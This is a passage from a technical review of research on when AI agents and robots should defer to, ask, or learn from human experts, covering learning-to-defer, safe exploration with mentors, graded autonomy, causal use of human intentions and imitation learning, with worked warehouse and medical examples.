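
| Task | Source of the human's answers | Gain from tracking time |
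|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Simulated, following the accuracy curves of three real annotators | 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points |
| The same kind of images | Real: 200 recorded answers from each of the three annotators | 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points |
| Chest X-rays | Simulated, from a study of tired radiologists, with the decline exaggerated | About 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
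| Hateful posts | Simulated, following invented curves | 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points |

Only the second row contains decisions that people made, and the smallest of its three gains could be noise. It is still the most informative row, because the gains were about the same size as with simulated experts even though the real annotators found some images harder than others. The simulated experts were equally accurate on every image at a given moment. No radiologist or moderator took part in any of the tests.

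Most of the benefit came from learning how a session usually goes. When Mou and colleagues withheld all information about whether the human's recent answers were right, accuracy on the everyday images fell by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A warehouse could get much of the same benefit from a timetable of when its operators tend to tire, as long as the operators follow that pattern.

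An agent that learns from the human's recent answers sees those answers only when it defers. Once it stops deferring to a tired operator, it can't tell when the operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

The calls themselves may also tire the operator. In the simulations, the expert's accuracy depends only on the time step, not on how many cases the agent hands over. If instead each call lowered the operator's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on the next ten calls, it would add an expected 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 errors. Counting those errors would raise the threshold for asking from 0.85 to 0.87, so the operator at 0.86 in the first example would no longer be worth asking. A separate 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues, which Mou and colleagues describe, does make accuracy depend on accumulated workload.

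Dang and colleagues study a setting where the available experts change over time. In each round, the agent sees a case and a list of available experts, and either answers the case itself or calls one of them. It then learns only whether that choice was right, so if it called an expert, it doesn't find out whether its own answer would have been right. The agent must therefore sometimes choose at random, or it could keep avoiding a good expert who made early mistakes.

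Their result is a theorem, so it holds whether the experts are people or programs. Under some technical conditions, regret, the difference between the agent's total loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T to the power 2/3 over T rounds. The upper limit on average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds grows eightfold. The experts' reliability may change from round to round, but the relationship between a case and its right answer has to stay fixed, and the theorem only compares the agent with simple linear rules.

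Random choices are tolerable when the worst result is a wrong label, but a robot arm that occasionally moves at random will eventually wreck the conveyor.

### When a mistake is permanent

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It gives the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent cannot try one and then switch to the other.

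Their agent avoids this problem by asking a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the present situation. The agent gets no reset after a failure, starts with no knowledge of its environment, may never meet the same situation twice, and never sees its reward. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. Some earlier work used a more lenient standard, based only on whether the agent did as well as possible from wherever it had ended up. An arm that destroyed the conveyor in its first minute could still meet that standard for the rest of the day.

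At each step the agent predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor took that same action in a similar situation when the agent asked for help before. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks for help and does what the mentor shows. It also occasionally asks at random, whatever the situation, to improve its predictions.

The safety of this procedure depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two, where L is a constant. Because the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby situation, a wrong prediction can do only limited harm.

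For a longer job the agent requires a closer match, and the harm from each wrong prediction shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows. In the simplest case, one number describes a situation. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a job of 10,000 steps then involves about 10 wrong predictions, each adding at most 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for a total of at most about 0.1. A job of 100 million steps involves about 100 wrong predictions, each adding at most 0.0001, for a total of at most about 0.01.

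The main theorem is that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the job. In the same simple case, the agent asks about 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps (10% of steps) and about a million in 100 million steps (1%). So the agent never stops asking, and becomes self-sufficient only in the sense that its questions become rare relative to the work.

Questions may also take very long to become rare. If n numbers describe a situation, halving how often the agent asks requires a job 2^(2n+2) times as long. That is 16 times for n = 1 and about 4 million times for n = 10. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is barely noticeable when n is large and the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting from recorded demonstrations could help considerably, since the agent would not have to cover every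 kind of situation by asking.

Unlike a system that learns to defer, this agent never compares its own chance of error with the mentor's. It treats the mentor as the standard and cannot detect the mentor's mistakes. It does need a reliable way to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, but detecting inputs unlike any seen before remains a major open problem.

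The agent's measure of distance also has to reflect differences in risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that measured only the difference in size would treat a dangerous spot as familiar. The carton with the wet base is a worse case because its image is almost identical to that of a dry carton. The agent finds a close match, sees that the mentor used suction there, and lifts. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant, which is often untrue when an operator stands beside the bin.

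### A mentor who is safe but not very good

Matching a mentor achieves little if the mentor is mediocre. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also allows for traps, but its agent can end up performing better than the adviser. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about how its environment works, picks one at random with probability proportional to its current plausibility, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. A separate routine determines which actions to delegate to the adviser.

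*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the adviser avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. An operator who never does anything dangerous but otherwise chooses grips almost at random would be enough. Because this operator's actions are all safe, each time the agent delegates, it can add the action taken to those it knows are safe. Unlike the agent of Plaut and colleagues, this one sees its reward, so it can work out which of the safe actions is best.

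The chance of a good action may be small, but the smaller it is, the longer the agent has to wait to see one. If the operator uses the best grip once in a hundred attempts, the agent will need around a hundred delegations on average to see it once. The bound in *More precise regret bound for DRL* therefore depends on the adviser's probability of taking an optimal action, as well as on the number of hypotheses. The bigger restriction is that Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of situations, actions and hypotheses. With finitely many situations, an agent can in principle ask about every one, so it doesn't need to judge which are similar.

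### Freedom in stages

Supervisory control includes levels of automation between acting alone and handing over completely. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let an agent learn which of four levels suits each action in each situation. The agent can leave the action to a person, act with a person's approval, act while a person watches, or act alone.

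The agent records whether the person approves, refuses or overrides its actions, and uses this record to predict how they will respond next time. It then plans the most efficient way to finish the task, counting the person's effort among the resources used. Designers set the initial limits on the agent's autonomy, which can be strict near pedestrians and looser on a motorway. The agent must get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy outside these limits. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration, and it replaces the free experimentation of ordinary reinforcement learning.

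They define the agent's competence for a given action as the most efficient level of autonomy, assuming the agent knows exactly how the person tends to respond. This is often the highest level the person will allow, but not always. If a supervised robot arm needs an override on every second bag, it may be more efficient for the operator to pack the bags.

In one simulation, a delivery robot crossed a campus with doors and pedestrian crossings. On its first trip it asked for approval before 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150 it had stopped asking, and it performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the other 12.5% to the person. By then it had received roughly 275 pieces of feedback and had settled on the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on that route. When the start and destination varied, the robot needed about 450 trips and 375 pieces of feedback.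 It probably stopped asking because, once it could predict that the person would say no, it saved time by leaving the door to them straight away.

All the feedback in these results was simulated. Basich and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually find its best level of autonomy if the person responds consistently, the pattern of responses settles, the agent keeps encountering every situation, and the person permits each step up to that level. But the agent learns how much freedom the person will grant, so a supervisor who underestimates it holds it back, and one who approves everything without looking would let it rise to a level where it does damage.

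Problems also arise here when the human can see something the robot can't. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If a person sensibly approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot. It will still settle on a level of autonomy, but that level may be so low that it keeps asking for help with doors it could have opened.

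The proof also assumes that the robot's abilities stay fixed, because otherwise the person's opinion of it might not settle. A robot arm that trains on its operator's corrections every night breaks this assumption, and both its skill and the operator's trust in it may keep changing. Basich and colleagues leave to future work how an agent could quickly relearn its proper level of autonomy after its abilities change.

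## Theory: using the human's choice as information

People base their choices on what they see, so an agent can learn something about the situation from a human's choice even when following it would be a mistake. An agent that hands over a decision only when the human is more likely to be right misses this information when the human is usually wrong.

### Gamblers who pick the wrong machine

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with an invented casino that has two new slot machines. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler goes to, although the gamblers don't know this. The casino does know, and its machines have sensors that detect drunkenness. It sets the chances of winning so that the gambler's natural choice is always the worse one:

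| Gambler | Lights | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 | Natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober | Blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Off | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

All four rows are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. An inspector who sends people to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum in the story. An ordinary learning algorithm that tries both machines gets the same 30% payout rate on each, so it has no basis for preferring either.

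Suppose an agent asks gamblers which machine they are about to play and sends them to the other one, without knowing who is drunk. Gamblers heading for machine 1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Machine 2 pays out 50% of the time for the sober ones and 40% for the drunk ones, or 45% on average. Gamblers heading for machine 2 also win 45% of the time on average when sent to machine 1. The agent's gamblers win three times as often as those who follow their inclination.

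The 15% comes from watching people choose, and the 30% from choosing for them. The 45% is a counterfactual result, showing how well people who are about to play one machine would do if they played the other. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these three kinds of causal knowledge seeing, doing and imagining.

### A physician who is always wrong

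The simulated physician of Zhang and Bareinboim, who did worse than random treatment but still improved the agent's results, works the same way. At each visit the physician measures the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone, and decides whether to give a drug. The patient then turns out healthy or not. The physician also knows the patient's mood and whether the patient is wealthy or poor, which the agent can't see for privacy reasons. When the hormone level is low, the chances of a healthy result are:

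| Mood | Means | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Wealthy | 20% | 90% | No drug |
| Positive | Poor | 90% | 20% | Drug |
| Negative | Wealthy | 80% | 30% | Drug |
| Negative | Poor | 30% | 80% | No drug |

The four kinds of patient are again equally common. The physician's choices succeed in (20 + 20 + 30 + 30)/4 = 25% of cases. Always giving the drug and never giving it each succeed in 55%. Doing the opposite of what the physician intends succeeds in (90 + 90 + 80 + 80)/4 = 85%. When the hormone level is high, the corresponding figures are 15%, 45% and 75%.

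At the low level, an agent that copied the physician would succeed 25% of the time. An agent that only decided whether to hand over the case would keep every case, because its own success rate is higher, at 55%. An agent could gain the other 30 percentage points only if it had access to the physician's intended choice.

The physician is so useful because the mistakes are perfectly consistent. With only two treatments, a physician who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. If the physician instead picked the better treatment in a random share r of low-level cases, following the advice would succeed in (25 + 60r)% of cases and reversing it would succeed in (85 − 60r)%. At r = 1/2, both rates are 55%, so the advice is worthless.

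### The counterfactual agent

Zhang and Bareinboim use the name counterfactual agent for one that sees the human's intended action before choosing its own. For a single decision, it chooses the action a that maximises

E[Y_a | s, x′]

where s is what the agent observes, x′ is the intended action and Y_a is the outcome if the agent takes action a. An agent that ignores the human can only maximise E[Y_a | s]. For a series of decisions, both agents also take into account how an action affects later ones.

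The counterfactual agent never does worse than the other agent because it can always disregard x′. Every policy available to the other agent is therefore available to it too, and the best policy in a set can't be worse than the best in any subset. It also never does worse than the human, because it can always carry out the human's intended action.

How much the agent gains by knowing the intended action in a single decision is

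(average over x′ of the best E[Y_a | s, x′]) − (the best E[Y_a | s])

In the casino this is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

The gain is zero if the human's decision depends only on things the agent can also see. The agent could then simulate the human by drawing a choice with the same probabilities, so the real choice gives it no new information. When the advice does carry information about something hidden from the agent, it has value only if it changes which action is best. Zhang and Bareinboim go too far when they call the advice indispensable whenever it carries such information. Suppose an operator intends to clamp a carton whenever its base is wet, but lifting the carton on a support plate works better than any other method whether the base is wet or dry. The operator's intention reveals the wet base, but the agent uses the plate either way.

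In their first simulation, the agents knew exactly how the treatments worked and only had to plan. The counterfactual agent collected a total reward of about 19,650, against 12,162 for an agent that ignored the physician, 12,147 for random treatment and 4,649 for the physician. A second agent that ignored the physician but used its memory of earlier visits to plan scored about the same (12,164), probably because the simulation draws the patient's mood and means afresh at every visit, so earlier visits don't help predict the present one.

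A real patient's wealth doesn't change at random between appointments. When a hidden factor persists, the human's past choices are also evidence about it, so the agent needs to keep a running estimate of that factor. Suppose the agent believes there is a 20% chance that a pallet has stood in the rain. The operator intends to clamp 90% of the cartons from a wet pallet and 10% of those from a dry one. One intended clamp raises the probability that the pallet is wet to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. Zhang and Bareinboim give the general formula for this updating, but the best policy becomes much harder to compute because the agent has to plan for every degree of belief.

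### Learning what a choice signals

An agent usually starts without knowing how outcomes depend on the action the human intends. Records of ordinary work show only how well people do when they follow their intentions, as with the 15% figure in the casino example.

Bareinboim and colleagues fill the gap by randomising separately for each intention. The agent interrupts the person just before they act, notes the intended action and sometimes picks an action at random. Among people who intended to play machine 1, the random choice is unrelated to drunkenness or the lights, so comparing the two machines within that group is fair.

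With only two possible actions, the agent can get by without this procedure if it has both ordinary records and a conventional randomised trial. Half the gamblers in the casino intend to play machine 1, and they win on it 15% of the time. Machine 1 pays 30% across all gamblers. If q is its payout to the people who intended to play machine 2, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

and q = 0.45. With three actions there would be two unknowns in the equation, and the agent would have to ask about intentions.

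In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm had about 150 fewer expected wins than a player who knew the gambler's state and the lights. An algorithm that also took account of the gambler's intended choice fell short by about 11 wins, and one that also started with records of ordinary gambling fell short by about 1. In a second casino, machine 1 won more often in the records (40% against 15%), while machine 2 won slightly more often in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). The best policy was again to reverse every intended choice, which won 45% of plays on average. The same three algorithms fell short by about 84, 13 and 5 wins in this casino. So most of the improvement came from knowing the intended choice, and the old records mainly saved the agent some early experiments.

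The physician example gave similar results when the agent had to learn. The average reward, which appears to be the number of healthy results per hundred visits, was about 79 for the counterfactual agent, 50 for the agent that ignored the physician, 49 for random treatment and 19 for the physician. The counterfactual agent settled on a good policy after 2 episodes of training when it started with 5,000 records of the physician's decisions, compared with 25 episodes without them.

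### What the argument needs

All of this depends on the human stating an intention each time, before anyone acts. If an operator simply grabs the joystick instead, the agent sees the intended action only as the operator carries it out, so it learns how clamping this carton turned out but can't try anything else. To use intentions, a system needs a step where the person says what they would do and the agent still makes the final choice, which takes the person's time in every case.

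The human must also keep responding to what they see in the same way. A physician who notices that the agent reverses every decision may reconsider. Once the physician gets more than half of the low-level cases right, reversing the decisions is worse than ignoring them. If the physician becomes perfect, reversal succeeds in only 25% of the low-level cases. A physician could also get their way by stating the opposite of what they want. The agent would notice either change only after its results had worsened.

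An agent also needs data to learn what a choice signals. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 11 trials of each action to detect a difference as large as the one between 25% and 85%, but about 1,600 to detect a difference of five percentage points. It needs these trials for each intended action in each kind of situation. With eight intended grips, eight grips to try and ten kinds of parcel, there are 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 combinations. The proof that the counterfactual agent never does worse covers only the best possible policies, so an agent that is still learning can do worse for a while if it divides its data by intentions that turn out to be uninformative.

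To learn that reversing the physician's choices works, the agent has to give some patients a treatment the physician would have decided against, which may be unacceptable. Both examples are also extreme by design, because the human always chooses wrongly and the agent has no other information. Researchers have used hospital records to test the separate question of whether real experts' choices reflect hidden information.

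### A limited budget of advice

If advice takes up the human's time, the agent may be able to ask for it on only some decisions. Zhang and Bareinboim's hybrid agent first decides, from what it sees, whether to consult the human. If it does, it learns which action the human intends and takes it into account. It can consult the human at most a fraction δ of the time.

Without the cap, the best policy for the physician example is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. With the cap, the decision to consult can't depend on advice the agent hasn't received yet, and the agent can't use advice it didn't ask for. These two added conditions make the problem nonlinear and harder to solve, but methods exist for problems of this type.

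In the simulation, caps of 10%, 50% and 90% gave the agent about 11%, 46% and 88% of the benefit of unlimited advice. The benefit was roughly proportional to the cap because consulting adds the same 30 percentage points at either hormone level, so the agent gains nothing by choosing which visits to ask about. In a warehouse, the agent could be more selective. If knowing the operator's intention added 30 percentage points on bags and 2 on boxes, and a fifth of parcels were bags, asking only about bags would give the agent nearly 80% of the total benefit.

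### Why no fixed rule combines two opinions safely

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) seems to conflict with the result that knowing the human's choice never hurts. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a carton is damaged, for which two or more parties each give a calibrated probability. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into one answer, for instance by averaging them or by going with the most confident party.

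Peng and colleagues require only that such a rule never be less accurate than the least accurate party. They prove that a rule can meet even this low standard only if it always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

Here is a small example, built in the way their proof suggests. An agent and an operator each estimate the probability that a carton is damaged:

| Number of cartons | Damaged? | Agent's estimate | Operator's estimate |
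|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | No | 2/3 | 0 |
| 6 | No | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 2/3 |
| 6 | No | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent and the operator are both calibrated. For example, two of the three cartons to which the agent gives a 2/3 probability of damage are damaged. Each alone would classify 15 of the 18 cartons correctly. But averaging their estimates gives "not damaged" every time, and so does trusting the more confident party, so either rule gets only 14 right.

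Calibration describes each party separately. When the operator puts the chance of damage at 1/4, a quarter of those cartons are damaged, but all of them are damaged in the cases where the agent puts it at 2/3. The same can happen at 95% confidence, so high confidence alone doesn't justify an exception. But if a calibrated party is completely certain, no other opinion can change the odds. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one arrangement that is always safe, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

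An agent with records of both estimates and the outcomes could classify all 18 cartons correctly. It would learn that a carton is damaged when one estimate is 2/3 and the other is 1/4, and sound otherwise. This rule would fail in some other warehouses, so the agent has to learn it from records of this operator at this bin.

The two results are compatible. The counterfactual agent chooses using data on how each action turns out, given what the human intended to do, in the environment where it works, and its guarantee is for a policy fitted to that environment. Peng and colleagues prove that no single way of combining opinions, chosen without such data, is safe in every environment.

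A group can also do better than its members if their errors are independent. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. There is no guarantee that a human and an algorithm err independently, though, especially if they look at the same image. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions where every mistake counts the same. But under squared error, which penalises a probability by how far it is from the truth, the plain average is safe.

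### Merging the two answers

Systems that learn to defer also use joint records, but they act on one party's answer and discard the other's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this wastes half of what the two parties know. In a warehouse version of it, a parcel belongs in one of four chutes, depending on whether it is large or small and fragile or sturdy. The agent can tell only the size and the operator only the fragility. If all four kinds are equally common, each of them picks the right chute half the time, and so does any system that hands the decision to one or the other. An agent that combines its measurement with the operator's observation is always right.

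The learning-to-ask method trains a standard model that works alone, an enriched model that also takes the human's input, and a rule for choosing between them. If the agent can ask only a limited number of questions, the best rule is to use them on the cases where the human's input is expected to reduce the loss most. The input can be an answer to the agent's question, but it can also be a measurement, a degree of certainty or a written report.

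At least three physicians had checked each of about 4,400 chest X-rays for four conditions. In a test on these X-rays, the benefit of merging over deferring depended on the form of the input. When the enriched model received only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, merging did no better than deferring, and both barely beat the simulated expert alone. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, its accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral.

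That comparison favours merging, because the richer input pools the opinions of several physicians, while the deferral system got one simulated verdict. The merged system outperformed both the expert and the machine alone only when it asked for advice on at least 95% of the images, which would save physicians very little work in most hospitals.

Pugnana and colleagues also found that if they trained the enriched model first, the system came to rely on it too heavily, and the standard model remained poor at the cases it had to handle alone. Adding a penalty for each question during training largely fixed this, as did training all the parts together.

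### Correcting an answer after asking for it

An agent can also ask for an answer and then adjust it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the agent's own forecasts have an average squared error of 9. The weather model's forecasts are always 4 degrees too high and would otherwise have an average squared error of 1, so their total is 16 + 1 = 17. Each request for a forecast adds 2 to the agent's loss. An agent that had to use the forecasts unchanged would never ask for one, since 17 + 2 is more than 9. If it subtracts 4 degrees from each forecast, its loss is only 1 + 2 = 3. Reversing the physician's decisions is the same idea applied to a choice between two treatments.

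In this method, the agent chooses an expert and a rule for correcting the expert's answer before it sees that answer. The correction depends on how far the answer is from the agent's own prediction, so the rule can remove a constant bias, shrink exaggerated differences or treat large disagreements differently from small ones. The agent learns a separate rule for each expert and a shared rule that it uses as a starting point for new experts.

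The agent has to decide whether an expert is worth paying while it is still learning how to correct the expert's answers. Suppose that after a few answers it subtracts only 1 degree instead of 4. The remaining error is 3² + 1 = 10, or 12 with the fee, so asking still looks worse than the agent's own error of 9. If the agent stopped asking for that reason, it would never learn the full correction. Montreuil and colleagues prove a limit on the total error that unfinished corrections can cause. Their agent uses this limit to judge whether the corrected answers could plausibly be worth the fee, and keeps asking as long as they could.

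Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's regret over T rounds, measured here against the best choice of experts and corrections, grows no faster than √T times a logarithm. The agent must find out the true outcome in every round, and the best correction must follow a fixed pattern that the agent's model can represent. Buying an answer must not change it. This last assumption is reasonable for a weather model, but a person who noticed the agent lowering every forecast might start to forecast higher.

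The tests used one synthetic data stream and three streams of real temperature records. Including fees, the method cost about 2% to 7% less than the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers without correcting them. Most of the advantage probably came from the corrections rather than from how the method chose whom to ask, because a simpler way of choosing did equally well on three of the four streams once it had the same corrections. On one stream, as the fee rose to fifty times its original level, the share of rounds in which the agent asked fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its advantage almost disappeared. The experts on the temperature records were simulated sensors and trained prediction models, so the tests don't show whether a person's errors are regular enough to correct.

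## Theory: when copying an expert works and when it fails

An agent that imitates needs the expert only during training, unlike the counterfactual agent, which needs the human in every case. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that behaviour cloning matches the expert's average result if the agent sees everything the expert's decisions depend on. Nobody has to specify the reward, because an agent that acts like the expert in every situation gets the same average reward.

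The proof assumes that the agent has learned the expert's behaviour exactly, which requires recordings that cover the situations the agent will meet. For copying to work, the expert also has to be good. A machine that sorts parcels into chutes by the colour of a printed label probably meets these conditions. Its camera reads the label as well as a person does, a few thousand recordings include every colour, and people rarely get the colour wrong.

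### Small errors that add up

Each parcel at the chutes is a separate decision, but when a robot arm reaches into a bin, every small movement changes what the camera shows next. If the copy strays two centimetres from the path the operator always took, it has no example of how to get back, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. Suppose that, in the situations the expert meets, the copy picks a different action with probability ε per step, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of T steps, the copy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

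T²ε

The square appears because one early error can spoil all the steps that follow. With 50 movements and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 2.5 bad movements per grasp. Doubling the length to 100 movements quadruples it to 10. In some problems the extra errors do grow with the square of the length, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

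1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains on the recordings as in behaviour cloning.
2. The agent performs the task itself, mistakes included. For every situation it reaches, the expert states which action they would take there.
3. The agent adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the agent keeps the policy that does best in validation.

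In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because the agent's mistakes at that stage lead to states the finished policy will never reach.

If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the operator can always bring the gripper back on course within three movements, u is about 3 and the bound falls from 2.5 to 0.15. If a wrong movement drops a jar, u can be as large as the number of movements left in the task, and the advantage disappears. The two values of ε also refer to different situations, and the agent may find it harder to predict the operator in the awkward positions it gets itself into than on the operator's usual path.

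DAgger requires a person to say what they would do while the agent keeps control, which is unnatural. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control switches constantly between the expert and the policy, the system oscillates and experts struggle to give useful corrections. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and hands control back once the system is safe, much like the warehouse operator with the joystick. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

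### How much asking really gains

For over a decade, the two formulas were the standard argument for asking the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed whole runs of the task instead of single steps, and showed that the square in the cloning formula came partly from how earlier researchers had analysed cloning.

In a small example, an agent has to choose among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the operator's, and the operator always does the same thing in the same situation. If a candidate would depart from the operator somewhere in more than 1% of runs, the chance that it agrees with all of 1,000 recorded runs is less than 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if nearly all the candidates are this bad, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them agrees with every recorded run. An agent that picks a candidate matching all the recorded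 runs will therefore very probably depart from the operator in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 50 movements or 5,000. If a run scores 1 for a parcel on the belt and 0 otherwise, the agent's success rate is then at most one percentage point below the operator's.

For an expert of this kind, the general bound is, up to a constant,

R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and R is the most that a run can be worth. If reward accrues at every step, R grows with T, so the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method of asking can improve on this for the same number of runs. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse. The experts there were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

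That comparison counts a run as one unit whether the expert performs it or labels it afterwards. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled situations instead. Its agent performs a run, then asks the expert to label one situation chosen at random from it. This method has a better guarantee than cloning if answering a question takes well under R/u times as much effort as recording one movement. If a run is worth up to 50 points (R) and a wrong movement loses at most 5 (u), the two methods break even when a question takes ten times the effort.

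On four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps each, asking the expert often needed far fewer labels than cloning, and with half the labels it matched or beat cloning on several tasks. The gain was smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were again trained networks, which can label a single frozen moment as easily as any other. A person shown one frame of a grasp may well need more than ten times as long to choose a movement as they would in the flow of work.

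Both papers assume that the agent can represent the operator's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this assumption fails, errors again grow with the length of the task. This also applies to methods that ask the expert, if they train on one step at a time. The packing robots that could not keep count of their shakes are a plausible example. In principle, the recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth in errors, but extracting it takes too much computation.

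People also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes a random wrong action at a fixed rate, and an agent that should perform as well as that expert would without the slips. If an operator slips on 5% of movements, about 8% of recordings with 50 movements are flawless, but only about one in 28,500 with 200 movements. After a slip, a recording shows situations that a flawless expert would never reach. The number of recordings that cloning needs can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task, while an agent that asks the expert about the situations it reaches itself needs a number that grows no faster than roughly the square of the length.

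Tests on addition and school mathematics, with language models as both expert and learner, agreed with the theory. It holds only if the agent knows the pattern of slips, or if the expert is otherwise consistent and the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action. A bad habit doesn't count as a slip, because the expert gives the same wrong answer every time the agent asks.

### Continuous movements

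The argument from whole runs depends on the copy doing exactly what the expert did. A robot arm that turns its gripper 31.4 degrees when the operator would have turned it 31.5 has already deviated. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, one millimetre would become 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

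This can happen even if the machine settles by itself after a push and the expert moves smoothly. In the construction, the agent cannot tell from the recordings which of two machines it is controlling, and any smooth policy that copies the expert well makes one of the two unstable.

This result describes the worst case for every method that learns only from recordings and produces a simple, smooth policy. But Foster and colleagues saw no such growth with their walking robot, which also has continuous movements. Plain cloning is safe if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, more complex policies also did better, especially those that predict several movements at once (action chunking).

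Researchers still disagree about why chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the expert's actions from earlier states reduces the growth of errors, and that a policy that simply acts on delayed observations gets the same reduction. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that accumulating errors played a large part only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. With larger datasets, it mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on the past as well as the present.

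### Braking because the brake light is on

An agent can also predict the expert's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives as its main example a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly on the road. When the dashboard is masked out, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

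The wrong rule can look very accurate. Suppose the driver brakes once in 200 frames, for 20 frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterward, when the light is still on. It is right on the other 198 frames, or 99%. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

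More input can therefore make a copy worse, because each additional input is another possible shortcut. Testing the copy on recordings it has not seen before doesn't reveal the problem, since the light and the brake go together in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent path:

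| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

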